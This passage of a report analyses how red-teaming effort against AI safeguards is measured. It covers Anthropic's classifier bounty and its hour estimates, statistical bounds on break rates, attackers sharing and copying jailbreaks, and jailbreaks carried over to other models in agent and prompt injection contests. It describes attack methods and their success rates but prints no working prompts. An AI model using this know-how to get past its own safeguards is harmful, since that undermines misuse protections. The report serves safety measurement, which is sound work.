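# Knowledge Spillover and Patching in Human Red-Teaming Campaigns

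## What a count of red-teaming hours measures

Human red-teaming is the practice of recruiting people to attack an AI system so that its developer learns how it fails before someone with bad intentions does. Much of this work concerns misuse. A large language model such as Claude or ChatGPT may contain enough knowledge of chemistry or biology to help someone build a weapon, so developers add safeguards, which are measures to stop users from getting harmful help from the model. Some safeguards are built in by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are external, such as a classifier, a separate model that checks the conversation and blocks it when the text looks dangerous. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block.

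Developers and the government institutes that test AI systems tend to publish how much work it took to break a system's safeguards, and developers seldom claim that nobody can break them. To measure this work, they organise a campaign, a bounded period in which recruits or volunteers attack the system and the organisers record what happens. The organisers decide what counts as a break, then report the effort-to-break, which is the attack work, usually in person-hours, that people spent before a break or per break.

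Measuring security by attacker effort is an older idea than language models. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted a security counterpart to the engineer's mean time to failure. Time alone would not work, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, a loose quantity that could include money, elapsed time, skill, and what the attacker learns by practising on another system. They also warned that such a measure depends on the attackers as well as the system, so quoting it without describing the attackers makes little sense.

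### The 2024 bounty

In 2024 Anthropic ran a campaign of this sort on Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard made up of two classifiers. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

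*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the campaign, which was a bug bounty on HackerOne, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Some 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including full-time bounty hunters, academics and newcomers. The researchers counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a description of how the safeguard worked. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain. Here it had to work on all ten questions.

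Anthropic had a language model grade each answer against a checklist of the key information in answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average. Over two months the participants filed 113 reports. Only one got all ten answers past that threshold, and it exploited a flaw in the deployment, not in the classifiers. The system would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product, so the red-teaming hours are evidence about a prototype that Anthropic could not have shipped.

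### From usage logs to 4,720 hours

Anthropic had to calculate red-teaming hours from logs of when each participant sent a query, because nobody recorded when participants started and stopped working.

The method divides time into buckets of equal length and counts a person as working during every bucket in which they sent at least one query. Suppose a participant sends messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:41. These messages fall into two buckets whether the buckets last half an hour or ten minutes, but the participant gets credit for an hour in the first case and twenty minutes in the second. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the bucket length, and the logs alone are not enough to determine the right length.

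To set the bucket length, the researchers asked active participants partway through the campaign how many hours they had worked, and 69 replied. They chose the length that brought the total hours from those 69 people's logs closest to the total from the survey. They then applied that length to everyone's logs, which gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, resampling the 69 respondents at random 100,000 times and refitting the bucket each time. They then tested the resulting intervals by splitting the respondents 1,000 times into 45 to fit on and 24 to predict. The ordinary intervals were far too narrow. To capture the 24 respondents' reported total in 90% of splits, the researchers had to widen the intervals to roughly the 0.05th and 99.95th percentiles, which gives a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. This explains why Anthropic's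 web summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports only more than 3,000 hours.

Scripts could also inflate the count, since a program can fill a bucket with queries while no one is working. When the researchers excluded queries sent faster than a human plausibly could, the mean changed by less than 150 hours.

The survey is the weaker point. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may overestimate the time people spent. As a precaution, Anthropic paid a flat $50 per reply and told people that the amount did not depend on the hours they gave. But people tend to remember when a session started and ended and forget the interruptions, and participants in a paid programme may like to look diligent. Any such inflation carries over almost fully into the result, because the fit lengthens the bucket until the hours calculated from the logs match the survey. The interval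 doesn't account for this inflation either, because it shows how well the method predicts the hours people report. If respondents overstated their hours by 30%, the true mean would be nearer 3,600.

However, a survey can capture work that the logs miss, such as an evening spent thinking or drafting prompts in a text editor. This work ought to count under Littlewood and colleagues' broad notion of effort, and using a longer time bucket is a crude way to include it.

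Hours from different campaigns are not directly comparable either, even at the same company. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on a successor system, using the same kind of logs but fixed five-minute buckets. The difference between 1,736 and 4,720 may therefore partly reflect how the hours were counted.

The definition of a break matters at least as much as the hours. In the 2024 bounty, nine reports got more than six of the ten answers past the half-detail threshold. If that had counted as a break, the same campaign would have produced nine, or about one per 520 hours. Some of those breaks would have meant little, though, because many of the highest-scoring reports beat the grader more than the safeguard, by rewording the question into something innocent or padding the answer until it hit enough checklist items.

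### The simplest model

To conclude anything from 4,720 hours without a break, we need a model of how attack hours lead to breaks. The simplest model has one parameter, the break rate λ (lambda), which is the chance that an hour of attack work produces a break.

The chance that one hour produces nothing is then 1 − λ. The chance that two hours produce nothing is (1 − λ) × (1 − λ), and so on, multiplying once for each hour. When λ is small, the result for T hours is almost exactly:

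P(no break in T hours) = e^(−λT)

In this model, the time to the first break follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ hours. The distribution is memoryless, so someone who has spent 500 hours without success can expect to need as many more hours as someone who is just starting. The hours of 183 people can therefore be added together, and a hundred hours from one person count the same as one hour each from a hundred people.

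Finding no breaks in T hours is consistent with a break rate of zero or close to it, but would be unlikely if the rate were high. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT), the probability of no breaks in T hours at rate λ, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λT = 2.996, or about 3. This gives the "rule of three": after T hours with no break, the 95% upper bound on the break rate is about 3/T.

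For the bounty, 3/4,720 is about one break per 1,570 hours. Using the low end of the hours estimate, 3,242, gives one per 1,080. The low end is the prudent choice, but it combines two uncertainties, so the overall confidence is closer to 90% than 95%.

Anthropic's bounty, with no break in 4,720 hours, supports the claim that a break takes at least about 1,570 hours on average, with 95% confidence. This is a third of the hours spent, and the same ratio holds for any campaign that finds nothing. To claim an average of at least 4,720 hours with the same confidence, Anthropic would have needed about 14,000 hours without a break. The true rate could be one break per 1,600 hours or one per million, and the bounty's result is consistent with both. Even at one break per 1,570 hours, a determined person is not safe to ignore, since someone who puts in 100 hours has about a 6% chance of success.

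Cunningham and colleagues rely on the same model with queries in place of hours. They rank four systems by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" found per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the unguarded model's detail. They chose this measure because the campaigns differed in size, but dividing by queries corrects for size only if the rate stays roughly constant. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against their version of the older two-classifier design, and one in about 198,000 queries against the newest system. The newest system may well be a large improvement, but the counts are so small that the ranking is suggestive at best. At the older system's rate, one would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and the model gives about a 12% chance of seeing one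 or none.

Red-teaming effort can also be measured in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had software generate 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, added 500 specified by an expert, and tested them all on several companies' models. Where no combination was universal, they used the rule-of-three constant in a cost formula to calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding one that was. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak among attacks of this kind, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 in each of five domains.

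The formula also discounts successful attacks according to how many techniques they share, which a plain count of hours does not do. Ten working jailbreaks that are variations on one idea are not ten separate discoveries. The formula makes no such correction for failed attacks, although a thousand similar failures are weaker evidence of strength than a thousand different ones. Hours without a success are likewise weaker evidence when they were spent on similar attempts.

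The analysis can also drop the assumption of a constant rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks over several turns, counts how many attack strategies it takes to get the first jailbreak for each harmful request, and allows the count to be infinite for requests that are never jailbroken. The resulting curve shows the share of requests not yet jailbroken after each further strategy. The discovery curve shows the share that have been, and the area under it summarizes how early the jailbreaks come. This method works whether the rate rises, falls or stays constant, but it needs many jailbreaks to draw the curve, and a campaign against a strong safeguard will not produce them.

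### What the model takes for granted

The arithmetic behind the rule of three is sound, but it depends on three specific assumptions. The first is that attackers do not affect each other, so one attacker's chance of a break in the next hour is the same whatever the others have tried, found or shared. The second is that past work does not matter, so hour 500 is as likely to produce a break as hour one. The third is that the target is frozen, meaning that the model and its safeguards stay the same from the first day to the last.

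The model does not require all attackers to be equally good. If they differ, the bound applies to the average hour in that crowd, which may be much less dangerous than an hour from its best member or from someone who never joined. For example, against one of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the bounty participants produced no jailbreak that answered all the target questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

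Littlewood and colleagues thought the assumptions reasonable for ordinary software failures, where inputs arrive more or less blindly. They doubted that the assumptions held for attackers, who learn, abandon exhausted lines of attack and talk to each other. In one of their examples, an attacker guesses a password from a finite list without repeating a guess. With 100 candidates, her first guess has a 1% chance of success, and after 90 failures her next has a 10% chance. She hasn't breached the system, but her list of failed guesses is now valuable, and she could sell it to another attacker, who would start where she stopped.

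The evidence from conventional computer security is mixed. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, ran intrusion experiments and divided the attackers' work into a learning phase, a standard phase of familiar attacks, and an innovative phase in which attackers have to invent new ones. They expected most successes in the standard phase, where times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. This gives some support to the simple model, but a bounty against a hardened safeguard probably falls mostly outside that phase. Anthropic had trained its classifiers with descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, and well-known universal jailbreaks were absent from the successful reports. Attackers were left to invent new techniques, and the experiments don't offer the same support for the simple model in that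 phase.

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), a later and larger study, tested the common assumption that intrusions arrive at a constant rate and found that a Pareto distribution fitted the time to the first intrusion significantly better. Under a Pareto distribution, the break rate falls over time, so some systems are compromised early and a few last very long. The study also found that successive intrusions into the same system tended to take less and less time. Neither work concerns language models, so they give a reason to test the constant-rate assumption on red-teaming data but can't replace that test.

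Red-teaming campaigns depart from the model in four main ways:

- Attackers share techniques with each other, so that one person's hours change another person's chances (knowledge spillover).
- Attackers arrive with jailbreaks that somebody made for a different model and that also work on this one (transfer).
- Attackers get better with practice on the target, so the break rate climbs as the hours add up.
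- Defenders change the safeguards in response to attacks (they patch), so the early hours and the late hours fall on different systems.

### Whose effort?

Even a perfectly measured total leaves open whose effort it describes, and there are at least three candidates.

The effort of a lone attacker is the work one person needs to succeed, starting from public knowledge and getting no help. This is the natural measure for someone worried about a solitary extremist. The 2024 bounty is weaker evidence about it than the total of 4,720 hours suggests, because 183 people shared those hours, at about 26 each. The split doesn't matter if the chance of success in each hour is the same regardless of earlier work, but if people get better with practice, 183 short attempts are a poor substitute for one person who keeps trying for a year. A public demo that Anthropic ran in February 2025, on a later version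 of the system, ended in a universal jailbreak.

The effort of a community that shares its findings is the total work its members do until one of them succeeds. Anthropic's prototype had one classifier on the input and another on the output, and getting past each may take a different trick. A lone attacker has to find both tricks, while two people in a group can each find one and share it.

The number of hours attributed to a single break can vary widely depending on whose work is counted. For the newest system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the participant who found the one high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work, while the whole campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours, nearly sixty times as many. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it makes the system look easier to break and doesn't estimate how long a typical person working alone would need.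 The 1,736-hour figure estimates that only under the constant-rate model, in which a break takes the same number of hours whether one person or a group works on it.

Someone who copies a finished jailbreak only has to find it, paste it in and perhaps adjust a few words, which may take minutes. Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1993 that some vulnerabilities allow many breaches to follow the first with little effort, so breaches come in clusters. A universal jailbreak is an extreme case, since the same text works for nearly every question in the domain and the user need not understand why. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks largely because they fear what a non-expert could do with one. The bounty provided no measure of the effort of copying, because its participants never produced a finished universal jailbreak to copy.

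## Attackers who share techniques with each other

When one participant in a campaign finds a break, others may learn how to reproduce it, and the reported effort-to-break then mixes the work of finding an attack with the much smaller work of copying it.

Suppose 50 people each spend 10 hours attacking a system. One of them finds a break and posts it in a group chat, and 40 of the others reproduce it in half an hour each. The organisers log 41 breaks in 520 hours, or about 13 hours per break. That average is far from both the 500 hours the group spent finding the break and the half hour each person spent copying it.

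The average depends heavily on how many people copy, even when the safeguard is equally strong. With k copiers, the average is (500 + 0.5k) / (1 + k) hours per break, which is 500 if nobody copies, 13 if 40 people do, and less than 2 if 400 do.

Copying also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. If the 41 breaks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average time per break would run from about 9 to 18 hours. But the campaign contains only one independent discovery, and one discovery in 500 hours is consistent with a rate anywhere from one per 90 hours to one per 20,000 hours.

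### Where attackers share

People who attack language models have shared their methods from the start. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, asked each one to suggest others, and coded about 27 hours of interview video for recurring themes.

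One conclusion of the interview study was that red-teaming is a team effort, even among people who belong to no formal team. Interviewees took ideas from each other's posts on Twitter and Reddit and from Discord and Slack groups, including an invitation-only Slack for professional red-teamers from different employers. One interviewee described a circle of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who kept adopting and reworking each other's ideas. A professional team first tried an academic framework, then went back and built up a set of tricks the way Twitter users did.

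Most interviewees did this in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also mentioned social credit, and one recalled a ChatGPT post that about 100,000 people saw. Some wanted a job in the field. Fame and job offers go to people who publish, so there was little reason to hide a good jailbreak. However, the researchers recruited people who post openly, so they would rarely have reached anyone who kept their jailbreaks private.

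Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collection websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own tags. These came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared a jailbreak only once and 28 kept revising and spreading theirs for more than 100 days.

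To find variants of the same jailbreak, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits separating each pair of prompts and sorted similar ones into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared each of these over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suspect that people pass on and adapt jailbreaks that work, while the rest soon disappear.

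New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit, and its users explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. With a delay like that, a month-long campaign could end before the technique reached anyone outside the group. Two equally skilled participants could then report very different hours of effort because only one belonged to the right Discord server.

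Copying is especially useful to beginners. In the user study *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people with varied expertise tried to write jailbreaks. According to a summary by Inie and colleagues, imitating existing prompts was one of three main approaches, and people without special training could write jailbreaks that worked.

### Reasons to keep a find secret

These studies describe a community of hobbyists who mostly attacked the ChatGPT of 2022 and 2023. Companies have since offered substantial prizes for breaking AI systems, which changes attackers' reasons for sharing techniques.

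Attackers already had one reason not to share jailbreaks. Developers read the same posts, so publishing a jailbreak can shorten the time it works. Inie and colleagues noted that the best-known public collections of jailbreaks also became a resource for model developers.

Prizes for being first give attackers a stronger reason not to share. In September 2024, Gray Swan AI ran a contest with $40,000 in bounties, in which entrants attacked 25 models without knowing who had made them. Early on, the contest paid for the first break of each kind, so anyone who posted a working jailbreak before trying it on every model would have been helping rivals win prize money. Even so, *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, Croft's account of competing in the contest, describes entrants trading tips and troubleshooting help on Discord while racing each other. This is one person's recollection,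 and the tips may have been general advice, which entrants could easily have shared while holding back the exact prompts that were earning them points.

Teammates share their finds with each other but not with everyone else. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) ran a contest, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, with more than 2,800 participants and $37,500 in prizes. Entrants had to make a language model ignore its instructions and print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They could work in teams of up to four, and some built tools for sharing prompts within the team.

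The HackAPrompt organisers also ran a live leaderboard. A leaderboard reveals no prompts, but competitors can infer from a sudden jump in someone's score that a better method exists, which is useful to know if they are about to give up. One team found a way to stop a verbose model from adding words after the set phrase, and Schulhoff and colleagues credit this discovery with a significant advance in leaderboard scores. The scores alone don't show whether rivals copied the method, guessed it or found it independently.

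Organisers and judges can pass on knowledge as well. A researcher from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, won the grand prize for the best single submission at a red-teaming challenge at the DEF CON hacking convention. In a later published account, the winner described getting advice from the organisers on where to look and from the judges on how to improve a report. That kind of help saves hours that don't show up in a log of the winner's time. The account came too late to affect that contest, but anyone entering the next one could read it.

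### How much copying takes place

Few large collections of attack prompts let researchers trace a prompt from one person to another. About 560,000 of the roughly 600,000 prompts from HackAPrompt come from a practice area where entrants were completely anonymous. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an online game in which over a million players had sent more than 40 million prompts and password guesses to language models guarding a password. The game's records follow each player's session from level to level, but a player who got the answer from a friend would have a very short session, much like a skilled player's.

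The game Tensor Trust provides better evidence. Each player writes instructions for a language model that guards their virtual bank account, and other players try to rob the account by submitting text that makes the model reply "access granted". According to *Tensor Trust* (2023), attackers don't see the instructions they are trying to defeat. Victims, however, can see the full text of every attack on their account, the model's reply and how much money they lost, so attackers can't keep successful attacks secret from them.

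In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the game's complete records of 563,349 attacks and tests from June 2023 to February 2024 to study whether victims went on to use the attacks they had received. A popular text may reach a player by other routes, and active players both send and receive more attacks, so a simple count would not answer this. For comparison, each time a player received a new text, the researchers selected up to five texts that other players had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours and that this player had not received. They then checked which of the texts the player used against someone else within a week.

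When an attack had beaten a player's own defence, the player reused it in 10.0% of cases, versus 0.03% for the comparison texts. Players reused attacks that had failed against them only 0.72% of the time, so they were mostly copying what they had seen work. About four fifths of the reuse over two weeks came in the first day.

Players might instead have picked up these attacks in a chat group they shared with the attacker. Chen and colleagues tested this by checking whether the victims also used other texts that the same attacker had sent elsewhere. The victims hardly ever did, which suggests that most of the copying came from the game's own record of attacks.

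They also traced each attack text back to its source. The table gives each source's share of about 300,000 attacks on other players, excluding very short texts and those containing the account's access code. The last column is the number of attacks divided by the number of successes.

| Where the attacker's text came from | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Attacks per success |
|---|---|---|---|
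| The attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 6 |
| The attacker had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 12 |
| Others had used it earlier, route unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 7 |
| The attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 25 |
| All attacks | 100% | 100% | 16 |

Across all attacks in this game, there was one success per 16 attacks, while players using their own texts needed 25. Copying therefore made breaking in appear to take about a third fewer attacks than it did for players with original texts. Even 25 probably understates how many attacks it takes to discover a working text, because if a player found one and used it successfully ten more times, all ten successes count toward that figure.

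Copying was most common among players who already attacked often. Those who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one, compared with 0.4 points for players who had made none. Very few players learned to attack by copying, since only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received any attack before launching their first. Participants in a red-teaming campaign are all attackers, so they probably resemble the busy players more than the average one.

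There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to a campaign against a frontier model. GPT-3.5 guarded most of the accounts, and an attack succeeded if it got the model to output two words. Such attacks are plentiful, whereas a jailbreak for a hardened safeguard may take hundreds of hours to find and be worth thousands of dollars. Most importantly, the game showed each victim the attack, while in a bounty the finder decides whether to share it. The study is strong evidence that people quickly copy a working attack when they see one, but it doesn't show how often bounty hunters would share one.

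### Duplicated failures

Keeping participants apart prevents copying but creates an error in the opposite direction. People who can't share what they have tried repeat each other's failures, and the organisers count every repeat as new effort.

Campaigns that report the same number of hours can have very different chances of finding a working attack. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible attacks works, and 50 people each have time to test ten. If they divide up the attacks, they test 500 and have a 50% chance of finding the one that works. If each person picks ten at random without talking to the others, they test about 395 different attacks on average, and the chance falls to about 40%. If they all begin with the same ten famous tricks, they test only ten attacks between them, and the chance is 1%.

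Real attackers fall somewhere between the random case and the famous tricks. In HackAPrompt, several teams separately discovered that submitting almost nothing made a model reveal its hidden key. If separate teams find the same successes, they very likely share many failures too, although failures get less attention and are harder to count. In Anthropic's bounty, if many of the 183 active participants began with well-known jailbreaks, which the classifiers had learned to block, they spent part of the 4,720 hours repeating attempts that had already failed for others.

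For isolated attackers, the rule of three still bounds the chance that one more hour from a similar person would produce a break. It doesn't bound the chance for an hour from a coordinated group, because the group would avoid repeating attempts its members had already made. A long campaign in which isolated participants find no break therefore makes a safeguard look stronger against organised attackers than the evidence warrants.

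Attackers who talk to each other mostly pass on what worked. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no system for recording their prompts and results, though many thought they should have one. Sharing successes can also lead everyone to work on the same idea. One interviewee compared the group chats to improv because people kept playing around with the same idea.

Counting distinct attacks would help with both errors, but someone has to decide when two attacks are the same. Chen and colleagues grouped texts by how many short character sequences they had in common. Their main threshold gave 121,226 groups, a looser one gave 98,695 and a stricter one 163,976. An assistant who did not know the study's questions compared 30 pairs of texts that the main threshold had separated and the looser one had joined, and judged that 73% of the pairs used the same technique. Schulhoff and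 colleagues sorted their entire contest into only 29 techniques. A campaign's number of distinct breaks, and therefore its hours per break, can depend heavily on the definition. Timm and colleagues' cost formula, which discounts jailbreaks that share techniques, avoids a hard cut-off but still needs a list of techniques to compare.

### A prize that others could take

A contest's scoring rules can also produce many breaks from one idea, even if nobody shares anything. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports automated attacks on 12 published defences and an online prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. Entrants tried to get AI agents doing simulated office work to carry out an attacker's task. The 10 models appeared under pseudonyms, sometimes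 with one of five defences in place, and entrants did not know that any defences might be in use.

The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and another entrant could "steal" the prize by finding a shorter one. They also awarded prizes of $250 to $8,000 to the seven highest scorers. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

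Nasr and colleagues write that people attempted each scenario "independently", which suggests that entrants could not see each other's prompts. The prize rules they set out don't specify whether a challenger could read the prompt to beat or only learn its length. If challengers could read it, they could take the prize largely by editing it, and many of the successes would be shortened copies. Otherwise, the finder had every reason to keep the prompt hidden.

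The contest's scoring rewarded people for resubmitting the same attack in fewer words, so its 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another can't be counted as separate discoveries.

The success rates look odd for a similar reason. For each defence, the organisers ran the same task with and without it and calculated the share of submissions that succeeded. When they used PromptGuard, a small model that scans text for injected instructions, the success rate was higher for five of the six models, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% for one of them. This is probably because different people took part in the two challenges, or because some of them found a prompt that worked and kept submitting shorter versions, rather than because the filter made those models easier to attack.

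Nasr and colleagues used a better measure to compare people with an automated attack. They treated all the entrants as a single attacker and counted a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded, so copying a successful attack on the same scenario did not raise the total. The entrants together broke all 29 scenarios in the comparison. The automated search broke 69%, and the best individual who attempted every scenario broke 75%.

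This measure still doesn't show how much effort the breaks took. Nasr and colleagues report that the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, while the automated search was allowed up to 800. The query budget appears to apply to each person separately, and up to 500 people attempted a scenario, so 50 queries each could add up to 25,000. The researchers acknowledge that the crowd had many independent tries and the search had one. The 50 queries leave out everyone else's attempts, as do the 30 hours that one finder reported in Cunningham and colleagues' campaign.

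## Jailbreaks reused from other models

A campaign's records also leave out work that attackers did on other models before it began. Attackers rarely start from scratch, since they can draw on public collections of jailbreaks, and experienced red-teamers keep the ones that worked for them before. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and practise on it in private. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which jailbreaks generated automatically on open models also worked on closed ones. The company that runs the closed model sees the finished attack but none of the earlier practice.

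Anthropic based its estimate of 4,720 hours on logs that begin with each participant's first query to the prototype. Someone who had spent the previous month developing an idea on another company's chatbot would look the same in them on the first day as someone who had never tried a jailbreak. Littlewood and colleagues wanted practice on other systems to count as effort, but a log of queries to the target can't record it.

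When the recorded effort leaves out earlier work, it understates the effort it took to create the attack. It also understates the effort a newcomer working alone would need, but not the effort needed by someone who copies the attack.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI systems. The report describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart, in which an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

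The 40-fold ratio compares the time to apply an existing attack with the time to find a new one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies said that the ten minutes on the earlier system were spent on "a public attack we already knew about". That figure excludes the time someone else spent inventing the attack. On the later system, AISI had to develop a new universal jailbreak.

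Later accounts of the result left out this distinction. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a shorter version for the public, presents the result as a 40-fold increase in the time required to find jailbreaks and doesn't mention the public attack. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, then called it a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

The ratio still usefully compares how long a well-informed expert needed to break each system on the day of the test. A criminal could have used the same public attack, so anyone who kept up with jailbreaking could have broken the earlier system in ten minutes. AISI's experts presumably tried the attacks they already knew on the later system too. Since they developed a new one, the familiar attacks had probably stopped working. AISI attributes the improvement to companies' extra layers of safeguards and their greater effort to find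 and fix universal jailbreaks.

The ratio doesn't show that inventing a jailbreak became 40 times harder. That would require knowing how long it would have taken to find a new attack on the earlier system, and AISI's team had no reason to look for one. The search became a little over twice as long if finding a new attack would have taken three hours, or about 20 times as long if it would have taken 20 minutes.

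The comparison also rests on one break per system. Even if both times had come from searches with constant break rates, as in the simplest model, the time to a single break varies so much that a 40-fold difference between two breaks would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600.

The time needed to jailbreak a system depends as much on the date of the test as on the system. The earlier system would probably have taken longer to jailbreak if it had been tested before the attack became public. The later system took seven hours, but anyone who obtains AISI's new jailbreak will be able to break it in minutes unless the developer has patched it against that attack.

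Comparing systems that a team tests at around the same time avoids part of this problem, because the same public attacks are available for each. Davies said one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He said the latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about five hours. The shorter times may still reflect how long the team took to apply a familiar attack. Davies called time-to-attack a "pretty rough metric".

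### One attack, twenty models

Suppose an attacker spends 200 hours inventing a jailbreak, then breaks 20 models with it after one hour of adaptation for each. The recorded effort per model could be 1, 11 or 201 hours, depending on whether the 200 hours are left out, divided among the models, or counted in full for each.

| Hours per model | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adaptation only | How long will this model last against someone who already has the attack? |
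| 11 | (200 + 20) / 20 | What does each break cost someone who wants to break all 20 models? |
| 201 | 200 + 1 | What would a break cost someone who starts without the attack and only wants this model? |

Each of the three figures is correct for what it measures, but adding or comparing them can mislead. Adding up the 1-hour figures gives 20 hours for the whole project, which leaves out the 200 hours of invention. Adding up the 201-hour figures gives 4,020 hours, because it counts the invention 20 times. If one evaluator records 201 hours for one model and another records 1 hour for an equally strong model, the two models look very different. AISI's ten minutes is like the 1-hour figure. Its seven hours is closer to the 201-hour figure, although it also leaves out whatever the team had learned from earlier models.

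The 11-hour figure depends on how many models the attacker goes on to break. It would be 41 hours with 5 models and 3 hours with 100. It measures the effort of attacking a whole industry, so it can change when someone attacks another company's product, even if this model stays the same.

Using the 201-hour figure assumes that the attacker could have invented the same attack against this model in 200 hours, which may be false. If she developed it on a weaker model, partial successes probably showed her what to improve. A strong model that refused every attempt would have given her much less feedback, so the search could have taken far longer.

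The effort needed to reuse an existing jailbreak on a new model depends on how often it works there. Two large contests provide evidence on this success rate.

### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan AI, the company behind the 2024 contest that Croft described, ran a larger one with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI models under pseudonyms. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, which the organisers released in four waves. In one scenario, the attacker had to make a medical clerk agent disclose another patient's records. According to Gray Swan (2025), entrants made 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

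The organisers ranked entrants by their number of unique breaks, which rewarded reusing one attack on many models. The top five tied at 924 breaks each, so the organisers ordered them by speed. That is about 31 breaks a day for a month, probably too many for anyone to have invented a new jailbreak for each.

Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, interviewed one of the five. In one scenario, the interviewee's general approach worked on every model except the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He spent several hours rewording it, gave up, tried a different idea and had a working attack in 10 minutes. Reusing the approach had saved him from searching for a new attack on the other models, but it delayed him on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His effort there could be recorded as several hours or as 10 minutes, depending on whether the failed approach counts.

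*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a transfer test that researchers ran after the contest. They screened the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. They then tried attacks that had succeeded on one model against each of the others. Attacks that had worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

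The researchers show the success rates for pairs of models in a heat map. The clearest figures in their text are for a single template, which can be reused by inserting a new harmful request. It worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from two other companies.

The collection also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had been in the contest. Across the tested models, a single attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attempts per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. During the contest, about one attempt in 29 succeeded. Much of the difference arises because the entrants had already done the work of finding effective attacks. The organisers awarded $171,800 in prizes, while running the models for the transfer experiments cost about $1,000.

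An attack labelled with the model it broke may have been developed against a different one. In the contest, attacks on OpenAI's o3 were among those that transferred best, but the organisers added o3 towards the end, and it received 13,958 attempts compared with around 100,000 for several other models. Entrants had already spent weeks collecting attacks that worked on other models. Many of the attacks that broke o3 may have been the best of that collection, which would help explain why they transferred so well. The researchers acknowledge that adding o3 late may also have raised the success rate of attacks against it.

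### The later competition

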